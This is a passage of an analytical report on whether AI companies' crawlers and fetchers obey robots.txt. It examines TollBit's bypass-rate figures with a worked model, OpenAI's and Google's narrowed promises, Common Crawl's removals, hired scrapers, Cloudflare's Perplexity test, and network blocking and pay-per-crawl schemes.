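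Each closed model was tested on 1,796 sentences. According to the table, Gemini 1.0 Pro reproduced 112 of them (6%), Claude 3 Haiku 95 (5%), GPT-4o mini 65 (4%) and Cohere's Command-R 33 (2%). The three open models reproduced between 1% and 3% of the sentences they were tested on.

Even these percentages are probably too high for the closed models, because the researchers listed the words of the missing sentence in the prompt and told the model to use them. After each failed attempt, they added the model's wrong words to a list of forbidden ones. Suppose an article begins "The council met on Monday", and the model is told that the next sentence must contain "mayor", "resigned", "the", "after", "an" and "audit". It could easily write "The mayor resigned after an audit" without having seen the article.

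The test of open models was stricter. Cui and colleagues could control which words these models produced, so they first excluded any that were not in the article. They checked this method on OPT, whose training data is public, and no sentence from outside that data reached the threshold. The 83 cases for open models are therefore better evidence of memorisation than the 305 for closed ones.

But a memorised sentence doesn't show who collected it or when. All the sentences used for the closed models were published before 10 May 2023, and OpenAI did not announce GPTBot until that August. The researchers used robots.txt files they collected in 2024. A developer could have copied the articles years earlier, when no site had a rule naming its crawler.

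The text may also have reached the developer indirectly. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that companies license data and buy it from firms that crawl the web. Common Crawl is another possible source, since 1,583 websites in the study's wider collection refused GPTBot completely while giving Common Crawl's CCBot full access. The memorisation test is reasonable evidence that some models contain text from sites that now refuse AI crawlers, but it can't show that any crawler disobeyed robots.txt.

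### TollBit's count of disallowed requests

Small experiments can't show how common it is for AI crawlers to disobey robots.txt across the web. The best-known attempt to measure this comes from TollBit, a company that gives publishers free reports on the bots visiting their sites. TollBit calculates a bypass rate, the share of AI bots' requests that go to pages robots.txt disallows.

| Period | TollBit's figure | What the percentage describes |
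|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 3.3% | Requests from AI bots |
| Q1 2025 | 12.9% | Requests from AI bots |
| Q2 2025 | 13.26% | Requests from AI bots |
| Q4 2025 | 30% | Requests from AI bots |
| First half of 2026 | About 15% | AI page fetchers seen on European sites |

The first large increase took only one quarter. According to TollBit's *AI Scraping Is On The Rise* (2025), AI bots made more than 26 million requests for disallowed pages in March 2025. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) shows that the rate barely moved in the following quarter. It then more than doubled by the end of the year.

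The 30% bypass rate for late 2025 comes from Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, which covers TollBit's report for the second half of that year. WIRED gave a figure of about 13% for the same quarter, but this is almost exactly TollBit's second-quarter result, so WIRED may have repeated the older number. Digiday also reports a 42% bypass rate for ChatGPT-User, which is more consistent with an overall rate of 30% than 13%.

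TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* summarised the same research by saying that robots.txt instructions were "largely being ignored". A bypass rate of 30% doesn't show that, because it is the percentage of requests that went to pages the bots weren't allowed to fetch, not the percentage of rules that bots ignored, which could be much higher or lower.

PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that about 15% of the page fetchers identified on European sites reached at least some disallowed pages. Unlike the earlier figures, this one is a share of fetchers, so it would be the same whether each of those fetchers had loaded one disallowed page or a million. The drop from 30% to 15% is therefore no sign that AI companies have become more obedient.

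TollBit has a commercial interest in these numbers, because publishers who think AI companies ignore robots.txt have more reason to become customers. It sells a "bot paywall" that asks AI companies to pay for pages, and it uses rising bypass rates to advertise its monitoring service. The figures may still be accurate, and TollBit did publish the low rate of 3.3%. But outsiders can't easily check the counts, because they come from its customers' private logs.

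The definition of a bypass is also broad. PPC Land reports that any request for a disallowed page counts, whatever the bot operator's stated policy. Requests from ChatGPT-User still count, even though in December 2025 OpenAI withdrew its promise that the program would follow robots.txt. The definition is useful to a publisher who wants to know how often bots request disallowed pages, but less useful for deciding whether a company broke a promise.

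Under the same definition, a crawler licensed to use a newspaper's articles would count as bypassing robots.txt if the newspaper forgot to remove an old disallow rule. A crawler that had not yet read a new rule would also count, and OpenAI tells site owners that its search systems can take about a day to adjust. A program that falsely called itself GPTBot could also add to OpenAI's total, unless TollBit checked where the request came from.

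The websites in the sample have changed too. TollBit found in mid-2025 that European sites received 27% fewer AI requests than American ones. A year later, Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* reported the opposite in an analysis of 3,906 publishers, with the median European site receiving four times as many requests as the median North American one. Crawlers may have changed their behavior, but new customers joining the sample could also explain such a large reversal.

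### How the rate can rise when crawlers don't change

Even with perfect logs, a rising bypass rate would not prove that crawlers had become less obedient, because the rate can also rise when more sites disallow them. Suppose a fetcher that never reads robots.txt spreads 1,000 requests evenly over 100 websites. If three of the sites disallow it, 30 requests go to disallowed pages and its bypass rate is 3%. If 30 sites disallow it, the rate is 30%, even though the fetcher behaves the same way.

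Obedient crawlers can push the combined rate up further, because by staying away from sites that refuse them, they reduce the total number of requests that TollBit would divide by. Suppose another crawler also wants ten pages from each site but always follows the rules. If three sites refuse both crawlers, the obedient one makes 970 requests, and the pair's bypass rate is 30 out of 1,970, or 1.5%. If 30 sites refuse, it makes only 700, and the rate is 300 out of 1,700, or 18%.

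Two quantities separate the effect of the rules from the behaviour of the crawlers:

- s is the share of requests that would go to disallowed pages if the crawlers ignored robots.txt completely.
- c is the share of those requests that the crawlers give up because of robots.txt.

For every request the crawlers would otherwise have made, they give up s·c and still send s(1 − c) to disallowed pages. The bypass rate r is therefore

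r = s(1 − c)/(1 − s·c)

TollBit measures r, but a claim that AI companies became less obedient is about c. Solving for s gives s = r/(1 − c + r·c). The table below treats all AI bots as a single crawler and shows how large s would have to be to produce TollBit's figures at three fixed levels of obedience (c).

| Bypass rate (r) | s if crawlers ignore every rule (c = 0) | s if they give up half (c = 0.5) | s if they give up 80% (c = 0.8) |
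|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (Q4 2024) | 3.3% | 6% | 15% |
| 12.9% (Q1 2025) | 12.9% | 23% | 43% |
| 30% (Q4 2025) | 30% | 46% | 68% |

As the last column shows, crawlers could have skipped 80% of disallowed requests throughout the series, but only if s almost tripled in the first quarter of 2025. New rules alone are unlikely to have caused that increase. According to TollBit, most publishers had already added rules for the best-known AI bots before 2025. The share of reputable news sites that disallowed at least one AI crawler did rise from 23% to nearly 60%, but over 20 months.

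The overall bypass rate could also rise because the mix of bots changes, even if no single bot behaves differently. TollBit found that requests from bots that load pages to answer users' questions grew by 49% in the first quarter of 2025. If these bots ignore robots.txt more often than training crawlers do, the overall bypass rate rises as they make up more of the traffic.

A rough calculation suggests that this effect was modest later in the year. Digiday reports that between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, requests from training crawlers fell by about 15% and those from fetchers rose by about 33%. If both groups began with the same number of requests and fetchers made every bypass, a combined bypass rate of 13% would mean a rate of 26% among fetchers. By the fourth quarter, fetchers would have made 61% of the requests. If their bypass rate stayed the same, the combined rate would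 have risen only to 16%. This calculation leaves out search crawlers, but it suggests that most of the increase to 30% had other causes.

TollBit's overall percentages support the claim that a growing share of AI requests to sites in its sample went to pages that the owners had tried to withhold. Possible causes include new disallow rules, new websites in the sample and worse behaviour by some crawlers, but the percentages can't show how much each contributed. They are therefore much weaker evidence that any particular company became less willing to obey robots.txt.

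The 42% rate for ChatGPT-User has the same problem. If the program ignores every disallow rule, then c is zero and r equals s, so the 42% would be the share of its requests that went to pages that disallowed it. The rate could later rise to 60% while c stayed at zero.

It would be better to measure each crawler's requests to a fixed group of websites before and after their owners disallowed it. If a crawler made 100 requests a week to these sites before the new rules and two a week afterwards, c would be about 0.98. Comparable sites that did not add rules would show how much its traffic would have changed anyway. Zhao and Berman used the same kind of comparison to estimate publishers' lost readers.

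Such a study would still need an earlier period for comparison. TollBit's series begins in late 2024, more than a year after AI companies started publishing the names of their crawlers. Without similar figures from when search engines did most of the crawling, the series can't show whether crawlers obey robots.txt less than they did then, or by how much.

### Refusals that robots.txt doesn't record

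The bypass rate covers only owners who expressed their wishes correctly in robots.txt, and many did not. Cui and colleagues found 98 websites whose published terms prohibited AI training. Only 43 of them completely disallowed GPTBot, and 18 gave full access to every AI bot the researchers considered. A crawler could follow robots.txt and still collect pages from those 18 sites. FineWeb, a public collection of training text, contained 197,151 pages from a slightly larger group of sites with such terms.

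Some site owners tried to block AI crawlers but wrote the rule incorrectly. Cui and colleagues found 74 files naming AI bots that used the line "Disallow: \*" instead of "Disallow: /", which blocks the whole site. The Weather Channel's site, weather.com, had the incorrect line for GPTBot. At least one common program for reading robots.txt treats that line as permission to fetch the whole site. A program that treated it as "Disallow: /" would count a visit by GPTBot as a bypass.

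Other website owners don't use the controls they have. Liu and colleagues examined the websites of 293 artists who used Squarespace, a website-building service with a single button for refusing AI crawlers, and found that only 17% had turned it on. In the survey, 75% of artists said they would want to refuse these crawlers if they could. Low bypass rates on artists' websites would therefore be weak evidence that AI companies respected the artists' wishes.

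### Which companies obey

There is fairly good evidence that the biggest American developers' training crawlers obey robots.txt. GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Meta's crawler all obeyed it on the test sites. In mid-2025, however, TollBit listed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon among the companies whose crawlers sometimes bypassed robots.txt. Its list does not separate training crawlers from other bots, so OpenAI may be on it because of ChatGPT-User alone. The results may also differ because TollBit's customers have articles worth taking, unlike the test sites.

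Anthropic and Google were not on the list. In 2024 Hardie cited reports that ClaudeBot ignored robots.txt, but Liu and colleagues saw it obey the file in the following months. TollBit found that Anthropic also respects rules written for Common Crawl's CCBot, which the standard doesn't require. In a separate test, TollBit saw Claude-User request robots.txt before loading a page. The page was open to all bots, so the test showed that Claude-User checks the file but not whether it obeys it.

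ByteDance's Bytespider has the worst record among the large training crawlers. It ignored robots.txt on the test sites, and PPC Land reports that in the first half of 2026 it reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had refused it. These similar results came from different methods, used more than a year apart. Neither Cui and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues found a promise by ByteDance to comply, which is true of few other large operators.

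Operators of search crawlers have the most to gain from sites continuing to admit them, and OAI-SearchBot and Applebot both obeyed robots.txt when they visited the test sites. The evidence on PerplexityBot is less favourable. Perplexity says that it follows robots.txt, but TollBit listed it among the companies that bypassed the file, and publishers have complained about it. The correct camera prices also suggest that it bypassed the file, but only indirectly. PerplexityBot's record is harder to interpret because it seems to serve as both a search crawler and a user-triggered fetcher.

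User-triggered fetchers comply with robots.txt least often. ChatGPT-User, like Bytespider, reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that named it in robots.txt. PPC Land notes that more sites refuse ChatGPT-User than any other fetcher, which gives it more opportunities for violations. Only 9% of European sites refuse Claude-User, so a low count of bypasses could mean either that it complies or that few sites name it. OpenAI, Perplexity and Google now all say that robots.txt need not apply when a person has asked for the page.

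Website owners can't tell from their server logs whether Google respects a refusal of AI training. Owners refuse through a robots.txt entry called Google-Extended, but no crawler visits under that name, and Google's ordinary search crawler fetches the page either way. An owner would need access to Google's training data to check compliance. Apple has a similar entry, Applebot-Extended.

Logs also miss AI bots that don't identify themselves. TollBit (2026) keeps an index of scraping services that AI companies can hire, and notes that many of these services don't follow robots.txt by default. TollBit reported in 2025 that some, including Firecrawl and Browserless, appear in server logs as the Chrome browser. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, also looks like Chrome and appears to send its requests from the user's own computer.

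This makes a fall in a company's recorded crawling hard to interpret. In the second quarter of 2025, requests from Perplexity's two declared bots fell by 19% on the sites that TollBit monitors. The company may have been fetching fewer pages, or, as TollBit suggested, it may have been using hired scrapers or crawling under other names. If so, its recorded bypass rate could have fallen even if it took as many disallowed pages as before.

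## How companies obtain pages without breaking their stated rules

When an AI company promises to obey robots.txt, the promise usually covers only certain named programs. Site owners, however, care whether the company uses their pages at all. A company can still use pages that an owner has tried to withhold by exempting a program from its promise, getting the pages from someone else, using one crawler for several purposes, or sending a program that the owner can't recognise.

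### How OpenAI narrowed its promise

Until 9 December 2025, OpenAI told site owners in its documentation that they could use robots.txt to manage GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User. That day, it removed ChatGPT-User from the statement and wrote that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to that bot because users initiate its visits.

Pieter Serraris, a digital marketing consultant, noticed the change and posted about it on LinkedIn. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Updates Its ChatGPT Crawler* (2025) marked the deleted and added words. PPC Land concluded that ChatGPT-User "will ignore" robots.txt, a stronger claim than OpenAI's "may not apply." That wording lets OpenAI obey the file in some cases and not in others, and a site owner can't tell in advance which it will do.

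The same update extended ChatGPT-User to requests from custom GPTs, the apps that outsiders build on ChatGPT, so the exemption now covers those requests too.

OpenAI still tells advertisers that its crawlers "respect these rules" and stop immediately when robots.txt disallows access. That statement is consistent with the new wording only if ChatGPT-User is not a crawler. OpenAI says ChatGPT-User doesn't crawl the web "in an automatic fashion", but describes it on a page titled "Overview of OpenAI Crawlers".

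ChatGPT-User may have started ignoring robots.txt before OpenAI changed the wording. In August 2025, *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* described a test in which Corral, Singhal and colleagues at Cloudflare asked ChatGPT about websites that disallowed all bots. ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped crawling. Yet TollBit reported a bypass rate of 42% for ChatGPT-User from October to December 2025. The new wording applied for only the last 23 days, a quarter of that period. If ChatGPT-User had obeyed every rule until then and its traffic had been steady, its bypass rate could not have exceeded 25%, even if every later request had gone to a disallowed page.

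Traffic may not have been steady, and TollBit may have counted other programs using ChatGPT-User's name. But the gap is large enough to suggest that OpenAI was breaking the old promise before withdrawing it.

Google took a similar position without withdrawing anything. It already had a category of "user-triggered fetchers", which includes programs for collecting news feeds and reading pages aloud. Google says that these programs "generally ignore robots.txt rules" because a user requested the page. According to its *Changelog*, Google added Google-Agent to the category on 20 March 2026. Google-Agent lets AI agents running on Google's servers browse websites and carry out tasks for a user, so the exception now also covers software that can work through a whole site.

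Perplexity says that its own fetcher, Perplexity-User, generally ignores the file for the same reason, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*. Of the four, only Anthropic says that its fetcher, Claude-User, obeys the file, but its promise covers only three named bots. Anthropic refers site owners to a separate page for Claude-Agent, the name used by browsers that Anthropic hosts so that Claude can complete tasks.

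### Whether a fetcher is like a browser

The companies defend their practice by comparing AI assistants to web browsers. As Search Engine Journal puts the argument, Chrome loads a page when you type its address, whatever robots.txt contains. People don't consider this a violation, because a person asked for the page. An assistant that loads the same page for the same person is arguably a browser too. Perplexity made this argument in 2025. In Fast Company Middle East's summary, the company held that a site should give a person's bot whatever it would give the person.

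The history of robots.txt offers some support. Koster wrote it for robots that followed links through whole sites and overloaded servers. A program that loads one page to answer one question does neither. Perplexity drew the same contrast, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, saying that a traditional crawler visits millions of pages to build a database, whether or not anyone has asked for the information.

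There is also a case for letting readers choose their own software. A blind reader may need a program to read an article aloud, and someone with poor English may need a translation. If robots.txt governed such tools, a newspaper could decide which ones its readers may use, and might allow Google's assistant but not a small competitor's.

Publishers reply that they lose the visit. People who read ChatGPT's summary of an article often never reach the newspaper's site, where someone using Chrome would see advertisements and might subscribe. TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) put the click-through rate from AI platforms at 0.27%, down from 0.8%, for publishers without licensing deals. This loss explains why owners want to refuse even a program that loads only one page at a time. It doesn't settle who is right, because readers who use ad blockers also cost the newspaper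 money, and robots.txt has never applied to them.

Thousands of separate questions may also look much like a crawl to a small site's server. Corral and colleagues counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from Perplexity-User alone. Serraris wrote that for some prompts, site owners saw two or all three of OpenAI's bots arrive, so one question can cause more than one visit.

The comparison with a browser also depends on who chose the page. If someone pastes an address into ChatGPT and asks for a summary, they have requested that page as a Chrome user does. If they ask which dishwasher to buy, they have requested an answer, and the software chooses which pages to open. This is closer to what a search engine does, except that the software fetches the pages after the question instead of before it. OpenAI and Google apply their exemptions to both cases.

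A narrower exemption would let a fetcher load any address its user supplied but require it to follow robots.txt when choosing pages itself. Anthropic promises to obey the file in both cases and still sells a competitive assistant, though its users will sometimes get a worse answer.

The exemption means that a site owner can't refuse ChatGPT-User and Google-Agent through robots.txt. The owner can still block them by technical means, because OpenAI and Google publish the names and internet addresses these programs use.

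### Pages that someone else collected

A developer can also train a model on pages that its own crawler never visited. The largest public source is the non-profit Common Crawl, which publishes one to four billion pages every few weeks. OpenAI used Common Crawl's archive to train GPT-3 in 2020, according to PPC Land. Developers have filtered the archive into more than 50 training datasets, including C4 and FineWeb.

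Suppose CCBot copied a newspaper's article in 2019, when the newspaper's robots.txt allowed it, and the newspaper disallowed CCBot and GPTBot in 2023. In 2026 a developer can still train a model on the article by downloading a dataset that contains the 2019 copy, without any crawler having disobeyed robots.txt.

OpenAI's wording for site owners does not clearly rule out training on copies of blocked pages obtained elsewhere. It says that disallowing GPTBot "indicates a site's content should not be used in training". This describes what the owner wants for any copy, but it isn't quite a promise that OpenAI will comply when the copy comes from another source. OpenAI has been more definite about its web browser, Atlas. *Publishers and Developers* says that OpenAI respects a rule against GPTBot for pages it acquires through people's use of Atlas, even if those people have agreed to let it train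 on their browsing. The company can therefore apply an owner's refusal to pages that GPTBot did not collect.

Before training on a dataset, a developer could also download the current robots.txt of each site in it and remove pages from sites that refuse its crawler. Longpre and colleagues retrieved these files for about 14,000 domains, so the method is practical at least for the largest sources. It would miss copies of an article on other people's sites.

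Common Crawl doesn't accept responsibility for what developers do with its archive. Stefan Baack, a former Mozilla researcher, suggested that Common Crawl require users to credit it, which would help publishers trace the use of their articles in models. Its executive director, Rich Skrenta, told Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* that this was not the organisation's job: "We're just a bunch of dusty bookshelves." OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023. In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), the organisation's reply to Reisner's investigation, Skrenta wrote that donations from AI companies cover a small part of its costs and give donors no control over what it collects.

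In the investigation PPC Land describes, Reisner also found millions of articles in the archive that readers normally have to pay for. Some news sites send the full article to every visitor and then check whether the visitor subscribes, and CCBot keeps the text it received. Skrenta replied that CCBot obeys robots.txt, does not log in to websites and does not go "behind paywalls". This may be technically true, since the newspaper's server did send the text, but a publisher that charges for the article would understand "behind paywalls" differently.

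Common Crawl's statements about removing old articles are harder to defend. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, asked it to delete their articles in July 2024. That December, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote that about half of the material "has been removed". Common Crawl told other publishers that the removal was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. But Reisner found many of these publishers' articles still in the archive, and no content file there appeared to have changed since 2016.

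Skrenta denied that Common Crawl had lied. He said it can't edit the archive files after publication, so it leaves the refused addresses out of later crawls and hides the old copies from its public search tools. His explanation confirms the main finding, because anyone who downloads the old files still gets the articles. A publisher told that half its material "has been removed" from the archive would reasonably have believed it was gone. On this evidence, Common Crawl broke its promise about removals, though it may have kept the one about robots.txt.

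*US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the trade body Digital Content Next sent Common Crawl a legal demand to stop collecting protected content from the group's members and delete what it already held. Common Crawl's public list of sites that have asked to opt out includes an entry covering more than 900 news websites.

### Hired scrapers

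Companies can also pay a scraping service to fetch pages on request. TollBit analysed nearly 40 such vendors and tested some of their products on its own server. None of the products it tested requested robots.txt before loading the page, and all identified themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Prices ran as high as $22.50 for 1,000 pages.

A scraper may not need to visit the publisher's site. Reddit has accused one vendor, SerpApi, of collecting its users' posts from Google's results pages. If so, Reddit's own server logs would not show the scraping. *The New York Times* and several regional newspapers have accused Brave Software of selling scraped copies of their articles to leading AI developers as training data, according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*.

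The evidence that this market exists is good, but there is much less evidence about who its customers are. Akamai, which like TollBit sells services for managing bots, reports that scrapers built to avoid detection generate nearly three times as much traffic as identified AI bots. Some of these scrapers may collect data for price-comparison sites or market researchers, and publishers can't tell from their logs who paid for a visit.

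A developer that hires a scraper to load a newspaper's page today is more clearly responsible than one that downloads Common Crawl, because it has caused the visit. Common Crawl's copies already exist, and the owners once allowed some of them. If the newspaper's robots.txt refuses the developer's own crawler, hiring someone else to fetch the page defeats the purpose of the developer's promise to follow robots.txt. But most companies have worded their promises to cover only their own named bots, so hiring a scraper would not break them.

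Buying information can also have milder effects. OpenAI says that if another search provider gives it the address of a disallowed page, Atlas may still show the page's title and a link. An owner who wants to prevent this has to add a "noindex" tag to the page and allow OpenAI's crawler in robots.txt, because the crawler must fetch the page to read the tag.

### One crawler for search and AI

Google can obey robots.txt and still get most of the pages it wants for AI, because few site owners are willing to block its crawler. Googlebot collects pages for both ordinary search results and AI Overviews, so a newspaper that disallows Googlebot to stay out of AI Overviews also loses its place in ordinary search results.

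TollBit found that Google supplied 80.5% of its publishers' referral traffic in the second half of 2025, while all AI applications together supplied 0.12%. A typical publisher in that sample could lose about one referral in 800 by refusing every AI application, but four out of five by refusing Googlebot.

The separate Google-Extended entry in robots.txt lets site owners opt out of some of Google's AI uses of their pages. Google revised its description of the entry in April 2025 and moved it to a separate page in November 2026, both times to clarify its scope. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare has complained to Britain's competition regulator that Google's single crawler is less transparent than Anthropic's three separate bots. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, and those tools work better when each crawler has one purpose.

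Combining purposes can be harmless, because the number of visits matters much less than whether the site's owner can refuse each use separately. OpenAI, for example, lets owners refuse either search or training even when it uses one visit for both, which also saves the site's server a second visit. The shared crawler names that Liu and colleagues found at Meta gave owners no such choice.

Google breaks no promise when a site owner allows Googlebot for fear of losing readers. The server log shows Googlebot fetching a page it was allowed to fetch, and the bypass rate is zero. The log looks the same whether the owner is happy for Google to use the page in AI summaries or strongly objects.

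### Visitors that owners can't identify

Robots.txt rules identify crawlers by name, but an AI browser such as Perplexity's Comet looks like Chrome, so publishers have no separate name to put in a rule against it. Developers can also rent cloud browsers controlled by an AI agent. TollBit says publishers can't distinguish these browsers from ordinary human visitors.

Detecting AI agents is difficult but possible. *FP-Agent* (2026) describes a detector that distinguishes AI agents from people by how they type, scroll and move the mouse. It identified all seven AI browsing agents in a test, while Cloudflare's bot detection identified one. Few owners of small websites could build such a detector themselves.

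AI agents can identify themselves to the websites they visit. Corral and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was signing its requests cryptographically, which lets a website check who sent them. Google began experimenting with the same method in 2026. A company whose agent visits under a browser's name has therefore chosen not to identify it, although the company may never have promised to.

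Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity in August 2025 was more serious, because Perplexity did run bots under its own name. Some Cloudflare customers had disallowed these bots in robots.txt and blocked them at the network level, but complained that Perplexity was still getting their pages.

Corral and colleagues bought several new domains and put up sites that no search engine had indexed and that nobody was likely to find. Their robots.txt files disallowed all bots, and the sites also blocked Perplexity's two declared bots. When the researchers asked Perplexity about the sites, it gave detailed information about their content. The researchers reported that when the declared bots were blocked, further requests came from what appeared to be Chrome on a Mac, using IP addresses that were not on Perplexity's published list.

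Cloudflare looked for the same pattern among its customers and reported 3 to 6 million such requests a day, across tens of thousands of websites. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic. When the researchers ran the same test on ChatGPT, it stopped when robots.txt disallowed access. It also stopped when they then removed the disallow rule and left only a network block.

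A Perplexity spokesperson first called Cloudflare's post a "sales pitch" and said that the post's screenshots showed no content being accessed and that the bot "isn't even ours", according to CyberScoop. The company later said that Cloudflare had mistaken 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a company that rents out cloud browsers, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity said that it used BrowserBase only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also defended its fetching as work for users, comparing it to a browser or an email client, according to Goodwin's *AI search fight*.

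If Perplexity's number is right, the company was responsible for at most 1.5% of the traffic that Cloudflare attributed to it. Cloudflare said only that it identified the traffic using machine learning and network signals, so outsiders can't easily check which company is right about the total.

A mix-up over BrowserBase's other customers could inflate Cloudflare's count, but it would not explain how Perplexity could describe pages on the test sites that almost nobody knew existed. Perplexity admitted that it sometimes used BrowserBase, which may be how it got those pages. Cloudflare has the better evidence on the narrower question of whether Perplexity got round the blocks on the test sites, though it sells bot-blocking services and had a commercial reason to publicise the result.

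Each fetch in the test followed a question about the site, which fits Perplexity's description of its product, so the test can't show that Perplexity was secretly building a large collection of pages. But the argument that a fetcher is like a browser justifies at most ignoring robots.txt, not returning under another identity after the owner has blocked the first one. Perplexity had published its bots' names and addresses, which told site owners how to recognise and refuse them. If Cloudflare's account of the test is correct, Perplexity made that information useless to the owners who relied on it, and so did not comply with its own policy on any careful reading.

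### What outsiders can see

The best-documented cases involve the organisations that publish the most. Reisner could check Common Crawl's statements about removals because Common Crawl's archive is open to anyone. Google keeps a dated log of changes to its crawler documentation, and Serraris could compare two versions of OpenAI's page. A company that buys pages from a private scraper publishes nothing comparable, and its purchases may become public only through a leak or a lawsuit. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to which companies take the most pages against the owners' wishes.

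These cases show how much a company gains by changing a promise before anyone catches it breaking one. In November 2025, a ChatGPT-User request for a disallowed page contradicted OpenAI's documentation. By January 2026, OpenAI had changed the documentation so that the same request no longer contradicted it, although the request harmed the publisher just as much. The change drew some critical coverage in the search-marketing press. Google avoided even that by placing a new product under an old exception. Anyone who counted only broken promises would have recorded an improvement at OpenAI and no change at Google. This is a reason to keep old copies of any policy that a company can rewrite by itself, including a safety framework.

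## What site owners turned to when requests were not enough

A company can rewrite its own promise to follow robots.txt, so many site owners looked for protection that did not depend on such promises. They blocked crawlers at the network, charged for pages, sued, and pressed for laws. In October 2026, four AI companies offered them a new voluntary signal.

### Blocking at the network

Many websites use a content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of a site on servers around the world and handles visitors' requests before they reach the owner's server. The network can therefore block a crawler whether or not the crawler has read robots.txt. Cloudflare, which has done the most to promote this kind of blocking, serves about a fifth of web domains.

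The network first looks at the visitor's user agent. Any program can call itself GPTBot, so the network also checks whether the request came from an internet address that OpenAI has published. A cryptographic signature is harder to fake. The bot's operator signs each request with a secret key, and the network checks the signature with the matching public key. In May 2026 Google published instructions for verifying its bots through one such scheme, Web Bot Auth. If a visitor claims to be an ordinary browser, the network has to rely on indirect clues, such as requests that arrive too regularly to come from a person.

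A site can refuse a visitor by returning an error code, usually 403 ("Forbidden"), instead of the page. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, recommends this for stopping user-triggered fetchers, since most ignore robots.txt.

On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare began asking the owner of each newly added domain whether to admit AI crawlers, and blocking the crawlers unless the owner agreed. This default matters because few owners act on their own, as the low use of Squarespace's opt-out button showed.

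A network can also exclude a crawler from many sites at once, which changes the result of the earlier model of repeated visits. Suppose a crawler takes disallowed pages from 100 sites behind one network. Each site has a 1% chance of catching it in any month, and the network shuts it out of all 100 as soon as one site does. The monthly chance of exclusion is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If being welcome is worth 10 a month at each site and d is 0.9, the crawler gains by disobeying only if the disallowed pages are worth more than 57 a month per site. If each owner had to catch and exclude the crawler alone, that threshold would be 0.9.

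In August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity's bots from its list of verified bots. Many sites are set to admit verified bots automatically, so a bot that loses this status also loses access to sites whose owners have never thought about it. But this penalty deters only companies that need to visit under their own names, and Perplexity apparently kept fetching pages through disguised browsers. It also lets one company, Cloudflare, decide which bots deserve trust while selling the tools to block them.

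Network blocking works worst against Google, because Cloudflare can recognise Googlebot but can't control whether Google uses a page for search results, AI answers or both. PPC Land reported that Cloudflare planned in 2026 to block Googlebot on sites that refused AI training, then dropped the plan. Site owners can still block Googlebot by accident. Fox warns that Cloudflare's "Block" setting for AI training also stops Googlebot, Bingbot and Apple's crawler from visiting for search, while the separate "Disallow AI Training" setting keeps the site in search results. Blocking Googlebot also keeps pages out of Brave's search engine, which Claude uses.

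Some of the engineers who maintain the internet's standards worry about this kind of damage. The Internet Architecture Board, a sister body of the IETF, held a workshop on AI crawling in September 2024 with publishers, AI companies and other groups. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) recounts that some participants saw distrust as the main reason sites were blocking crawlers' addresses. Participants expected the blocks to interfere with harmless uses such as search, and several feared the blocks would end up "locking down the Web".

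In June 2026, Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and other AI services for British users (Chan, 2026, Associated Press). Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* adds that the order covers model training and gives Google nine months to comply. Google said it would offer the new control worldwide.

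*Google’s AI advantage*, from Cloudflare, argues that Google should instead run separate crawlers for search and AI. Site owners could then block the AI crawler at the network level and check their logs to confirm that it had stopped visiting. With a setting inside Google's own software, they have to trust Google to apply it. But unlike robots.txt, the British order is legally binding, and the regulator can impose sanctions if Google disobeys.

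### Charging for pages

Publishers that block crawlers can sell them access. When Cloudflare introduced default blocking in July 2025, it also began a trial of "pay per crawl", which lets a site owner set a price for each request. A crawler that requests a page receives code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price, and gets the page if its operator agrees to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it on to the site owner.

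The scheme works only if sites can block crawlers that don't pay, since a crawler has no need to pay for a page it can take for free. Scrapers for hire also limit what publishers can charge. The most expensive one TollBit found charged $22.50 per 1,000 pages, or 2.25 cents a page. A publisher that asks for five cents a page is competing with a vendor that will fetch the same article for less than half as much, though the buyer takes on some legal risk by using the vendor.

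This may help to explain the market Pachal (2026) describes in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*. AI companies have begun paying for pages they use in answers, but they set the price. Data brokers resell scraped content, a business Pachal puts at an estimated $1 billion, and very little of the money reaches the newsrooms that produced the content.

Newer schemes charge AI companies per answer instead of per crawl, because a company can fetch an article once, store it and use it many times. If a company crawls an article once and uses it in 10,000 answers, the publisher earns one cent at a rate of one cent per crawl, but a dollar at a hundredth of a cent per answer. In November 2026 Yahoo became the first company to take a licence from the Internet Licensing Collective, which pays publishers for content used in AI search (Guaglione, 2026, *Yahoo becomes first licensee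 of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*).

Charging per answer makes payment harder to check than charging per crawl. A publisher can count crawls in its own server logs, but only the AI company can count the answers that used an article. The publisher must again rely on the company's word unless it has a right to audit the company's records.

Publishers also bargain better together, because an AI company can usually manage without any one of them. In October 2026 Meta postponed new commercial terms by a month after publishers jointly objected to how it would use their content, according to Guaglione's *Meta delays rollout of updated commercial terms amid publishers' collective pushback* (2026). Meta said it would use the time to explain the changes, so the publishers had so far won only a delay.

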